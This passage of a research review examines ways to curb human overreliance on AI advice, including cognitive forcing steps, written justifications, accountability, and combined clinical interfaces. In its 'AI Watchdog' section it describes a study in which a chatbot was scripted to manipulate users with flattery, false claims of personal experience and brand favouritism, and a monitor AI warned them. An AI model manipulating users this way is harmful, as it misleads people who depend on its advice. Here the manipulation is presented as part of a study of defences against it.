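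In *Impacts of cognitive forcing and need for cognition*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2025) then tested with 373 people whether three cognitive forcing steps reduced the effect of biased advice about such emergencies. None did, but the study could have missed a small reduction. Bias is a difference between two groups of cases, and detecting a change in that difference takes many more decisions than detecting a change in accuracy.

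Changing the advice did work in the earlier experiment. One version of the AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending a response. People who saw these flags kept their original, unbiased pattern of decisions, even though the AI behind the flags was just as biased. Unlike a forcing step, this took no extra time. It is also a reasonable alternative to forcing in other settings. For example, the chest-pain system could report "abnormal heart tracing" and leave out "give a blood thinner", although the physician would then lose the benefit of the recommendation when it was right.

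### Why the results differ

Forcing can only help people use what they already know, but a lack of knowledge can't explain why it failed with biased advice. People in the earlier emergency experiment made unbiased decisions when nobody advised them, so they already had the knowledge they needed.

The kind of error fits the pattern better. A person can spot a missing ingredient by checking the photograph, or a hallucinated policy by checking the document, but bias may not be visible in any single case. Suppose that people working alone would send the police to 40 of every 100 emergencies, regardless of who was involved. A biased AI recommends the police in 40 of every 100 emergencies involving white men and 60 of every 100 involving Black men. About 20 of those 60 recommendations come from the bias, but each may look defensible by itself. A forcing step makes the operator look harder at the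 current case, but the evidence of bias comes from comparing it with other cases.

So an error can be systematic, and in principle learnable, even if a careful operator couldn't detect it when making the decision. Showing operators how the AI's recommendations differ between groups might help more than making them pause, but none of the forcing experiments covered here tested that.

The AI's bias was easier to see in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, where people classified tissue images in a simulated medical task and the AI's recommendations were noticeably wrong. The third experiment was based on the idea that doing the task unaided first would protect people from the AI's errors later. This differs from commit-first because people do the unaided work before the whole AI-assisted task, which gives them a chance to learn what a right answer looks like. The idea makes sense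 when anyone who knows the task can spot the error, but it offers less for the mental health emergencies, where people already decided without bias when unaided and were still swayed by the AI.

The type of task matters as well, though the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much. Forcing most clearly reduced overreliance in two tests, on meals and faces, that involved short choices. The tests with long plans and written replies gave weaker or unclear results. A long output has more places where an error can go unnoticed, and a question that the designer wrote in advance will usually be about a different part.

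In the opinion article *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) attribute the mixed record of remedies for overreliance to a lack of theory. They argue that researchers have concentrated on behaviour and on building more tools, without explaining how people take an AI's output into their own thinking. The title suggests one approach, asking what possibilities an interface brings to mind. On that view, a 30-second wait and a question about the aorta are very different, even though both count as forcing, because only the question brings an aortic tear to mind.

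The effect of long use is mostly unknown. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the one on company policies about 30 and the one on AI plans about an hour, so none of them can show how people treat a forcing step after many uses. One worrying result comes from the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, in which people in the write-first group relied on the AI more when the step was absent, using its text in 61% of those tasks. The researchers suspect that people were compensating for the effort they had spent on other tasks. One participant complained, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch".

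The evidence for this compensation is weak, because the 61% was not quite significantly higher than the 42% in the highlighting group. If it is real, any hospital that forces physicians to think about some patients and not others could improve results for the chosen patients partly at the expense of the rest. A trial that measured only the chosen patients would not detect that loss.

### Who benefits

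Buçinca and colleagues reported that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, although the previous section showed that the difference was less clear than the abstract implied. Later papers often repeat the claim. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* supports it by citing the meal experiment and other work in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations given without a recommendation. The other work provides some independent support, because an explanation without a recommendation also leaves readers to finish the reasoning themselves.

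In the experiment on AI plans, need for cognition was only marginally related to accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking, the readiness to consider evidence against one's own view, was much more strongly related. The adjusted analysis links it to less accurate feedback, which is a strange result, but one that reversed labels in that analysis would explain.

People also differ in whether they want the advice. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) asked 810 people to decide whether statements about food were facts or myths, for an imagined pamphlet on children's health, and let them choose whether to see ChatGPT's decision and explanation. How they used this option depended on their usual way of making decisions. Having to request advice will therefore be a strong barrier for some staff and almost none for others. The people who most need to think for themselves may request it every time.

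None of this is enough to justify sorting staff by personality. The differences between people are uncertain, and the differences between tasks look larger.

### From crowdworkers to experts

Many experiments on AI advice recruit people from websites for small paid tasks. They earn more by finishing quickly and face no consequences for a wrong decision about a fictional patient, so they may accept advice more readily than a professional would. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for this pattern in studies of AI-assisted decisions. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not.

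Five of the nine studies used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their real work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. The other two used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field.

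This comparison is suggestive, but the dozen or so studies differed in other ways too. Most of those that found automation bias involved predictions about the future, which are harder than judgements about the present and may encourage people to rely on the AI. Studies of experts also tend to be small, so some may have missed a bias.

Other evidence shows that expertise does not reliably protect people from following bad advice. In the emergency experiment, both clinicians and people without clinical training followed biased recommendations. Choosing between an ambulance and the police may not be most clinicians' usual work, so that result could still fit the survey's pattern. The mammography experiment is harder to reconcile with that pattern, because reading mammograms is radiologists' usual work and even the very experienced ones did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

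If experts do overrely less, forcing has less overreliance to reduce. In the meal experiment, forcing cut agreement with wrong advice by 16 points, or a quarter. If experts accepted wrong advice only 20% of the time, the same proportional cut would lower this to 15%, a drop of 5 points instead of 16. The step would take just as long, and an expert's time costs more. But an expert who rejects wrong advice is more likely to know the right answer, so more of those rejections would lead to correct decisions.

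Few studies have tested cognitive forcing directly with experts, and their results conflict. The SLOW checklist tested by O'Sullivan and Schofield did not improve diagnoses by medical staff, although the test did not involve AI. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people made more accurate decisions, and used AI more appropriately, when they formed a hypothesis before seeing its recommendation. They add that experts usually have a view of a case before they consult a system, so showing the AI's answer first may be unnatural. If so, commit-first would add very little work for an experienced physician, who would only be recording what they were already thinking.

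### Hullman's objection

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, has objected that cognitive forcing is an unsurprising remedy. People who think more about a decision will often make fewer mistakes but take longer. We learn little from another experiment showing this unless we know when the extra thinking is worth the extra time.

The objection is a strong one against how researchers have usually reported these experiments. A result such as "forcing reduced overreliance" leaves out how much time people spent and how much good advice they rejected, so a hospital can't decide from it whether to use forcing.

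Making people think more is a less obvious remedy than it sounds, because it does not correct every error. In experiments with three different forcing steps, there was no sign that any of them reduced the influence of biased advice.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest treating a forcing function as a change in how much effort each of the operator's options takes, since it requires work that the operator could otherwise avoid. One good reason to override the operator's own choice about how hard to think is that the operator may misjudge how likely the AI is to be wrong, like a physician who has seen 200 correct answers in a row. Another is that the operator saves the time while someone else bears the risk. For example, skipping a three-minute check can make sense for a busy physician but expose the patient to far too much risk.

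Incentives can narrow that gap without a forcing step. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people sought and followed the AI's wrong advice less, answered more accurately, and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

Treating forcing as a cost also makes it possible to say when it pays. The condition is

(1 − a) × w × L − a × r × M > C

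where a is the share of advice that is right. When the advice is wrong, w is the net share of cases in which the step turns a wrong final decision into a right one. When the advice is right, r is the net share in which it does the reverse. L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, M is the loss from rejecting right advice, and C is the cost of the step in each case.

In the meal experiment, a was 0.75, w was 0.19 and r was about 0.05. If both kinds of error do equal harm, forcing prevents a net one error in every 100 cases. At 30 seconds a case, each error prevented takes 50 minutes of work, which is worthwhile for diagnosing aortic tears but not for planning dinner. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, even an instant forcing step is worthwhile only if L is more than about 2.4 times M. These figures depend on the estimate of r, which is very rough.

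A hospital could measure its own values before making a forcing step compulsory. It would need a few hundred old cases with known outcomes, the AI's advice on each, and two groups of its own physicians, one with the step and one without. The AI's advice should be right in most of these cases, as in ordinary use, because r is multiplied by the larger share and a small error in r can reverse the answer.

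## Justifications written by the operator

A written justification requires the operator to state in their own words why they accept or reject the AI's advice, whereas most forcing steps leave little trace of what the operator was thinking. In the chest-pain case, the physician might type "abnormal heart tracing, sudden pain, blood pressure equal in both arms". A colleague can later compare this note with the patient's record.

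Signatures, tick-boxes and menus of reasons look similar to written justifications but take less effort. A signature establishes who is responsible, but neither a signature nor a tick-box such as "I have reviewed the evidence" requires a reason. Menu choices are easy to count and search, but the designer has already worked out the possible reasons, and the operator only has to find one that isn't obviously wrong. A free-text field requires the operator to compose the reason, although software can easily confirm only that the field isn't empty.

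### A better decision or a better record

Having to write a reason for a decision might improve it, because a physician who can't think of a good reason may reconsider. The written reason also gives others a record they can use to investigate an error, train staff or correct the AI. A justification field can serve one purpose without the other. If a physician writes a note before ordering a drug and then deletes it, the note may improve the decision but leaves nothing to review. A reason typed at the end of the shift can help an investigator, but by then it's too late to change the decision.

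Recorded justifications can be valuable even when writing them changes no decisions. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined the remarks that clinicians typed when they overrode automatic alerts in an electronic record system. Of the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. Clinicians had explained what was wrong with the alerts, sometimes rudely, but their explanations only helped once somebody read them. If they had instead chosen reasons from a menu with no option for "this alert is broken", that information would have been lost.

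A missing reason also makes a decision hard to review. *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* argues that, for people trying to reduce antibiotic misuse, an inappropriate prescription and one without a documented reason are functionally the same. It suggests that health systems consider requiring a reason, which pharmacists have wanted for decades.

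### When expecting to explain improves thinking

The hope that writing will improve decisions rests on research into accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to somebody else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and asked when accountability reduces a bias, leaves it alone or makes it worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and if the audience:

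- has views that they don't know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they reached the decision, more than about which decision they reached;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

Philip Tetlock, one of the two psychologists, told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

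The 1989 experiment *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* helps explain why the timing and audience of a justification matter. People who knew their audience's views tended to shift their own towards them, which takes little effort. People who didn't know those views and hadn't yet taken a position thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already committed to a position put most of their effort into defending it.

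A justification field could easily fail these conditions. If it appears after the physician has read the AI's diagnosis and clicked "accept", the physician is already committed. If hospital managers have been urging staff to use the AI more, the physician also knows which answer those managers want. The audience can also affect the type of reason people give. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among advertising managers, found that having to justify a decision can make people favour whatever way of deciding their department respects, such as numbers in research and personal judgement in creative work.

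### Accountability for the process or for the outcome

A written justification holds the physician accountable for the process of reaching the decision, whereas a hospital could instead hold them accountable for the outcome, such as whether the diagnosis was right.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the arguments for holding intelligence analysts accountable for their outcomes and for their process. Judging analysts by outcomes can punish them for events nobody could have foreseen. It may also lead them to defend early mistakes or make easy predictions to improve their record. But process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous instead of understanding the world. Tetlock and Mellers see the 2007 version of ICD 203, the intelligence directive described earlier, as mainly a form of process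 accountability. They suggest that some accountability for outcomes could offset its weaknesses.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) cite evidence that people who must justify their reasoning often consider more of the relevant information but are also more likely to consider irrelevant information. For example, a physician might factor a patient's irrelevant mild fever into the diagnosis just to have something to write.

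Accountability for outcomes has had mixed effects on the use of AI advice. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used the same kind of hotel-review task as Schemmer and colleagues, with an AI that was wrong on half the reviews. In the first experiment, 40 people received a fixed payment and 45 lost part of a bonus for every mistake. When a mistake cost $0.80, people switched to right advice more often than those on fixed pay and resisted wrong advice about as well. When a mistake cost $0.10, they resisted wrong advice less well than people on fixed pay. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 49% with the bonus and 48% without it.

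### Accountability and automation bias

The most relevant experiments on accountability come from a group that studied automated aids in aviation in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the group's simulated flight task. Students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and many had an automated aid that signaled when to respond. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not signal, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Overall, the aid was still useful. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

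*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used this kind of task to test whether accountability would reduce errors. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Few other studies have found a remedy that reduces errors of omission. The result also suggests that the benefit depends on what people are accountable for, so a hospital that holds physicians accountable for speed shouldn't expect the same reduction in errors.

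The result was less clear for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would be accountable. This had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because most pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. The same may be true of physicians. However, pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

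Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), people chose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. They checked its recommendations more thoroughly if they had read that the system could make errors, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. A statement of responsibility doesn't specify an audience or require an explanation, so it lacks most of what Lerner and Tetlock consider important. The line "the clinician remains responsible for the final decision", which often appears beside AI advice, probably has the same weakness.

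### Who has to write

Writing a reason takes effort, and operators can avoid that effort by choosing an option that doesn't require one. Designers often ask for a reason only when the operator overrides the system, because an override seems unusual and in need of explanation. This makes accepting the advice easier than overriding it, which is the wrong incentive if operators rely on the system too much.

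| Who must write a reason | Cheapest choice | Error it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Only operators who reject the advice | Accept | Overreliance |
| Only operators who accept the advice | Reject | Underreliance |
| Only operators who change their first answer | Keep the first answer | Underreliance |
| Every operator | None | Neither directly, but everyone writes more and may write carelessly |

We can estimate how strong this pull is. Let q be the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. L is how much the operator minds accepting wrong advice, M is how much they mind rejecting right advice, and J is the effort of writing the reason, all measured in minutes of work. If only a rejection needs a reason, the operator rejects the advice when

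q × L > (1 − q) × M + J

which is the same as q > (M + J) / (L + M).

Suppose operators must write a reason only when they reject the AI's advice, and that writing it takes two minutes. An operator who would give up 20 minutes to avoid wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the advice now rejects it when they think it is more than 55% likely to be wrong, instead of 50%. For an operator who would give up only four minutes, the threshold is 75%. One who would give up only two minutes never rejects the advice. If only acceptances needed a reason, the thresholds would be 45%, 25% and 0%. A one-sided requirement therefore affects people who are tired, rushed or indifferent much more than people who care a great deal about the decision.

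One-sided requirements make sense when the designer already knows which choice is usually wrong, as is often the case with overprescribed drugs. Designers know this much less often with AI advice, because the right choice depends on whether the AI is right in that instance.

### Reasons for prescribing antibiotics

The best field evidence for requiring written reasons comes from a trial that did not involve AI. Most coughs, colds and similar infections in adults are viral, so antibiotics don't help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial's "accountable justification" prompt. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason in free text, with no ready-made reasons to choose from.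 Other clinicians could see the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician left the field blank, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices over 18 months. With the prompt, the share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. Without any of the trial's interventions, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because all the clinicians had been taught the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The researchers estimated that the prompt itself, a single text box, reduced the share by about 7 percentage points.

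In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the antibiotic prescribing rate fell by 8.0 points among clinicians who had only the justification prompt and by 8.6 points among those with no intervention. Without the comparison group, the first drop could have been mistaken for an effect of the prompt. The two groups had three and four clinicians, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether the prompt works.

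The main trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from writing the justification. Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to work by signalling that antibiotics were not recommended, exposing the decision to colleagues, and making "no antibiotic" the option that took no extra effort. Any of these could have reduced prescribing even if no clinician thought harder about a patient. Clinicians could also avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, such as pneumonia.

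The effect faded after the prompt was switched off. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, the antibiotic prescribing rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months, while in practices without any intervention it fell from 14% to 12%, so the gap shrank from about 8 percentage points to 2. Among clinicians who had received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* notes that the follow-up covered 7,489 visits.

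The prompt may have worked more by hindering physicians than by teaching them. This suggests that having to justify their use of AI wouldn't make physicians better at judging AI advice when the justification field is absent. That isn't a reason to reject the prompt, since a hospital can leave it on.

### Officials who had to explain departures from a score

Two public systems required officials to give a reason when they departed from a computed score, with very different results. By the reasoning above, both should have encouraged officials to follow the score.

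In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when they set bail. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law produced only a small increase in releases, which eroded as judges returned to their old habits. About 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% were. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that, even though judges had to give reasons, they were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

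From 2014, a computer in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change a profile if they justified the change. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, report that staff did so in 0.58% of cases. They attribute the low rate to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

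The formula may reconcile the two cases. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, so writing a few words of explanation is worth the small effort to avoid that risk. A job-centre clerk with a queue of clients has less to lose from a wrong profile, and may expect changing it to attract more scrutiny than leaving it alone. The audience also differed, since judges are far more independent of their superiors than clerks are. This is only an interpretation, because nobody varied these factors experimentally.

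Neither case is evidence about calibrated reliance, because override rates don't show whether the operator or the system was right. The clerks' override rate of 0.58% would be about right if the profiles were nearly always accurate, but alarming if they were wrong for one person in five.

### A required reply to a warning about AI

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether requiring a written reply adds anything to a warning. The researchers recruited 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an AI chatbot. They scripted the chatbot to try to manipulate each person ten times, with tactics such as flattery, false claims of personal experience and favouritism towards a brand. For example, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate AI monitored the conversation and appeared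 as a cartoon dog that barked when it detected manipulation.

Each of the five groups had 30 people. Two groups learned about the tactics before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Whenever the dog barked, two other groups got a warning with a question to think about. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

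| Group | Followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning with a required written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning did significantly better than no intervention. The required reply, which the researchers had predicted would work best, did not differ significantly from no intervention or from the dismissable warning.

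The experiment makes it unlikely that requiring a reply greatly improves this kind of warning, but it does not show that the requirement made the warning worse. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true difference between the two warnings could be anywhere from a 20-point disadvantage for the required reply to a 1-point advantage. Reliably detecting a real difference of 9 points would take about 70 people in each group instead of 30.

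The number of warnings may have been part of the problem. The monitor's error rates imply that each person in the required-reply group had to write about 13 replies over 28 turns of conversation, including about four on turns where the researchers had scripted no manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues set no minimum length or content rules for the replies, so people may have been typing just "ok" by the end.

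The reply also lacked most of the conditions that make accountability effective. People were prompted to reconsider what the chatbot had written, not to justify their own choice. They had no reason to expect questions about their answers, and choosing the worse hotel had no consequences for them. With the antibiotic prompt, clinicians had to explain their own decisions, colleagues could read the explanations, and the patients were real. A hospital that copied only the text box from that trial might get results more like those of AI Watchdog.

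### Rationalising a choice already made

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that having to reply may have led people to look for reasons to support what they were already inclined to do, but they didn't test this explanation. It fits the 1989 finding about people who have already committed themselves, and it is the most serious objection to the design. For example, a physician who has accepted the diagnosis of a heart attack can easily list three findings that support it. Writing them down may make the physician more confident without prompting them to consider an aortic tear.

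One remedy is to have operators write their justification before they see the advice, so that they know from the start that they will have to explain themselves. But committing to an answer first tends to make operators defend it, and writing a justification probably makes this worse because they then have an argument to defend as well.

A better version might first ask the physician to list the important findings and what would distinguish the most dangerous explanations, then show the AI's answer, and then ask for a diagnosis. The physician would still think about the case before seeing the answer, but without committing to a diagnosis early. This would take longer, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

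### Boilerplate

People who have to write the same kind of reason many times a day will reuse their wording. Phrases such as "clinically appropriate" and "agree with AI" fit any decision. Even a specific-sounding reason may be false. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked the reasons clinicians gave for overriding drug-interaction warnings. In 121 appropriate overrides, the clinician had indicated that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the patients' charts showed that they did so in only 43 (36%).

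This damages the record as well as the decision. An investigator who counted the stated reasons would conclude that the hospital was monitoring patients closely, so the reasons are more misleading than a blank field would have been.

Having someone read a sample of the entries should help, because it gives operators a real audience. The sample can be small. Suppose a senior physician reads one entry in 20, chosen at random. If a colleague writes ten empty justifications a week, there is a 40% chance that the senior physician will read at least one of them in the first week and a 92% chance within five weeks. The reviewer should also compare some entries with the patient's chart, because the words "will monitor" don't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

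If the people who review justifications always approve of agreeing with the AI, or question only overrides, operators will soon learn that agreeing is safer. Reviewers should examine justifications for both accepting and rejecting the AI's output, including in cases that turned out well. If they look for faulty reasoning only after bad outcomes, operators will learn to write defensively.

### Justifications drafted by an AI

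A language model can write a fluent, specific justification in seconds, so an operator in a hurry can easily use one to fill in the field. The AI that gave the advice may even offer to do it. A model-written justification under the operator's name doesn't show that the operator thought about the case, and it makes the record look as if the operator and the AI independently reached the same conclusion.

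Operators who edit an AI-drafted justification are unlikely to do much of the thinking they would have done by writing it themselves. The NASA staff who tested PaperTrail kept most of an AI's draft even when they could see which claims lacked support, and a busy physician would have far less time. Blocking copy and paste would stop only operators who are unwilling to retype the text from another screen.

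Some help from AI may be harmless, such as software that transcribes a physician's dictation, because the physician still does the reasoning. A model could also compare each justification with the AI's answer and send close copies to a human reviewer, though operators might then get past the check by asking an AI for a paraphrase.

The most promising remedy is to require the operator to cite a specific piece of evidence, preferably one that the AI didn't have. The interlock that asks for the blood pressure in both arms could be extended to make the physician also state what the readings imply about an aortic tear. A model could invent the numbers, but the physician would then be signing a false measurement, which is much more serious than writing a vague sentence. The requirement also helps prevent errors of omission, because the physician has to go back to the patient for information that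 the AI's answer may never have mentioned.

Compulsory questions like this one are feasible for chest pain but much harder for an unusual benefits claim. When no single measurement would settle the question, the form could instead ask for the strongest evidence against the decision and where the operator found it. That is harder to answer with a stock phrase, and a reviewer can check whether the source exists and contains what the operator claims.

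## Combining the designs in high-stakes work

Each of the four designs can fail in its own way: operators leave evidence links unopened, misread percentages, type empty justifications and click through forcing steps. An interface that combines all four might compensate for some of these failures, but each design takes time to use, and one can make another less effective. Researchers have mostly tested the designs one or two at a time, so the case for combining all four is an inference from separate experiments.

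### One case through all four designs

Suppose the man with chest pain arrives at a hospital whose software uses all four designs.

1. Before any advice appears, the physician enters the main findings, including the blood pressure in both arms, and names the likeliest diagnosis and the most dangerous alternative. The form warns that a colleague may read the reasons for the final decision. The physician enters readings of 150 and 110, then "heart attack" and "aortic tear".
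2. The AI's answer appears, giving a 60% probability of a heart attack and 23% for an aortic tear. The screen marks one claim as the weakest, that the X-ray shows a normal aorta. Beside it are the words of the X-ray report, "lungs clear, heart size normal".
3. The physician accepts or rejects the advice and must give a reason either way, citing at least one piece of evidence that the AI didn't have. The physician writes, "Arm pressures differ by 40, X-ray report doesn't mention aorta, scan before heparin."

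The operator has to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, because a judgement made afterwards can't be independent of it. Judging first also guards against omissions, such as the blood pressure in the other arm, which was missing from the AI's answer. Asking the physician for two candidate diagnoses instead of one should make them less committed to defending either.

The uncertainty and the evidence appear together so that the physician who sees a figure of 60% can use the links to find what to check, and use the uncertainty to decide which link to open first. The physician writes the reason last because it has to cover the final decision. But the requirement is stated at the start of the form, since people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming a view, that they will be accountable.

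Research with airline pilots supports a similar order. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, studied how AI could help pilots choose an airport when they have to divert. Zhang concludes that the AI should support the steps leading up to the decision and give any recommendation towards the end. This part of the work was mostly qualitative, so it doesn't show how much the order improves decisions.

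The combined benefit of the four designs is also uncertain. Suppose each design alone cut acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter, as forcing did in the meal experiment. If the four worked independently, together they would lower acceptance from 64% to about 20%. But if they all helped operators catch the same errors, the ones anybody would notice on a second look, acceptance would fall only to about 48%. The actual figure is probably closer to 48%, because all four designs depend on what the operator knows and can find out.

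### Where one design undoes another

A list of sources can lead users to discount a low confidence score. Even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, so a physician who sees "60%" above five links may assume that the links resolve the uncertainty. A better layout shows the confidence level and evidence for each claim, and clearly marks unsupported claims.

One design can also reduce the use of another. In the experiment with medical questions, a diagram that scored each step of the AI's argument made people much less likely to open a link. Model-written explanations can draw attention away from the documents they summarise.

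The designs can also reinforce a shared mistake. The physician's first diagnosis, the AI's answer and its 90% confidence score may all rest on the same abnormal heart tracing. A written justification then looks like a fourth reason for confidence. The form should therefore ask for the strongest evidence against the diagnosis, even when the physician and the AI agree.

The designs also take time from each other. If a physician has two minutes and the compulsory fields take 90 seconds, only 30 seconds remain for reading. Physicians will usually neglect the evidence links, because the software can't easily force anyone to read the sources.

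### A chatbot and a dashboard with the same evidence

How an interface presents evidence can affect reliance even when the evidence doesn't change. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The participants had experience with AI, but the researchers don't describe them as drone operators, and they reviewed past incidents rather than responding to live ones.

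Each person judged 20 alerts before and after using their assigned interface. The AI's verdict was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also had a dashboard of charts showing the measurements behind the verdict and what would have changed it. A third group could ask a chatbot questions, and it answered in prose using the same analyses.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
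|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Held out against wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decision right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The dashboard and the chatbot both raised people's accuracy to about the level of the AI alone, which was right on 70% of the alerts. But when the AI was wrong, people became much worse at keeping their own right answers, and with the chatbot they gave up nearly nine out of ten of them. They rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 compared with 3.90), so choosing by user ratings would have favoured the interface with which people gave up more of their right answers.

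Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made wrong advice easier to accept. That is plausible, but the comparison between the two interfaces is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had 19 people, each person saw at most six wrong verdicts, and the published tests cover only the overall difference between the three groups. Given how much individuals varied, the 18-point gap in RSR between the dashboard and the chatbot could easily be due to chance, though the fall from 57% to 11% is much harder to explain that way.

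This is a reason for the combined interface to show the original evidence next to the AI's claims instead of having a chatbot describe or interpret it. The physician should see the words of the X-ray report.

### The cost in 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. Suppose also that a 30-second wait cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48%, the average effect of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Operators would then accept 24 wrong answers instead of 32, so the wait would prevent 8 errors.

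The AI is right in the other 950 cases. If the wait leads operators to reject 8 more of these answers, the gain is lost. That would lower acceptance of correct answers by only about 0.84 percentage points (8 / 950). The wait also adds 8 hours and 20 minutes of work.

This calculation assumes that everyone who resists wrong advice decides correctly and that everyone who rejects right advice makes an error. The first assumption overstates the benefit of the wait. If only half of those who resist find the right answer, the wait prevents 4 errors, and the gain disappears once acceptance of right advice falls by 0.42 of a point. The second assumption often overstates the harm of rejecting right advice. A doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis of a heart attack will probably order a scan, which delays treatment but may do no lasting harm. If only one in four such rejections led to an error, acceptance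 of right advice could fall by 3.4 points before the gain disappeared.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice did ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even point would be 8.4 points. In the meal experiment, forcing seems to have raised the error rate on right advice by about 5 points, though that estimate is very rough. At that rate, the wait would cause about 48 errors and prevent 8. That would do net harm if all errors were equally bad, but would still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did ten times the harm.

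A hospital would struggle to find out whether the wait reduced its physicians' acceptance of correct advice by more or less than 0.84 percentage points. If physicians normally accept 95% of correct advice, reliably detecting a fall of that size takes about 11,000 decisions with the wait and as many without it. With 300 old cases, nearly 40 physicians in each group would have to judge every case.

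The calculation becomes less favorable as the AI improves. The table holds the fall from 64% to 48% constant and varies only how often the AI is wrong. The last column assumes that operators don't reject any more correct advice than before.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors averted per 1,000 cases | Fall in acceptance of right advice that cancels the gain | Waiting time per error averted |
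|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 5.3 points | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 16 | 1.8 points | 31 minutes |
| 5% | 8 | 0.84 points | 63 minutes |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.16 points | 5.2 hours |

Five hours of a physician's time may still be worth spending to prevent a death. But at a 1% error rate, almost any loss of good advice would outweigh the benefit, unless some errors were much more harmful than others.

### Rare errors, habituation and alert fatigue

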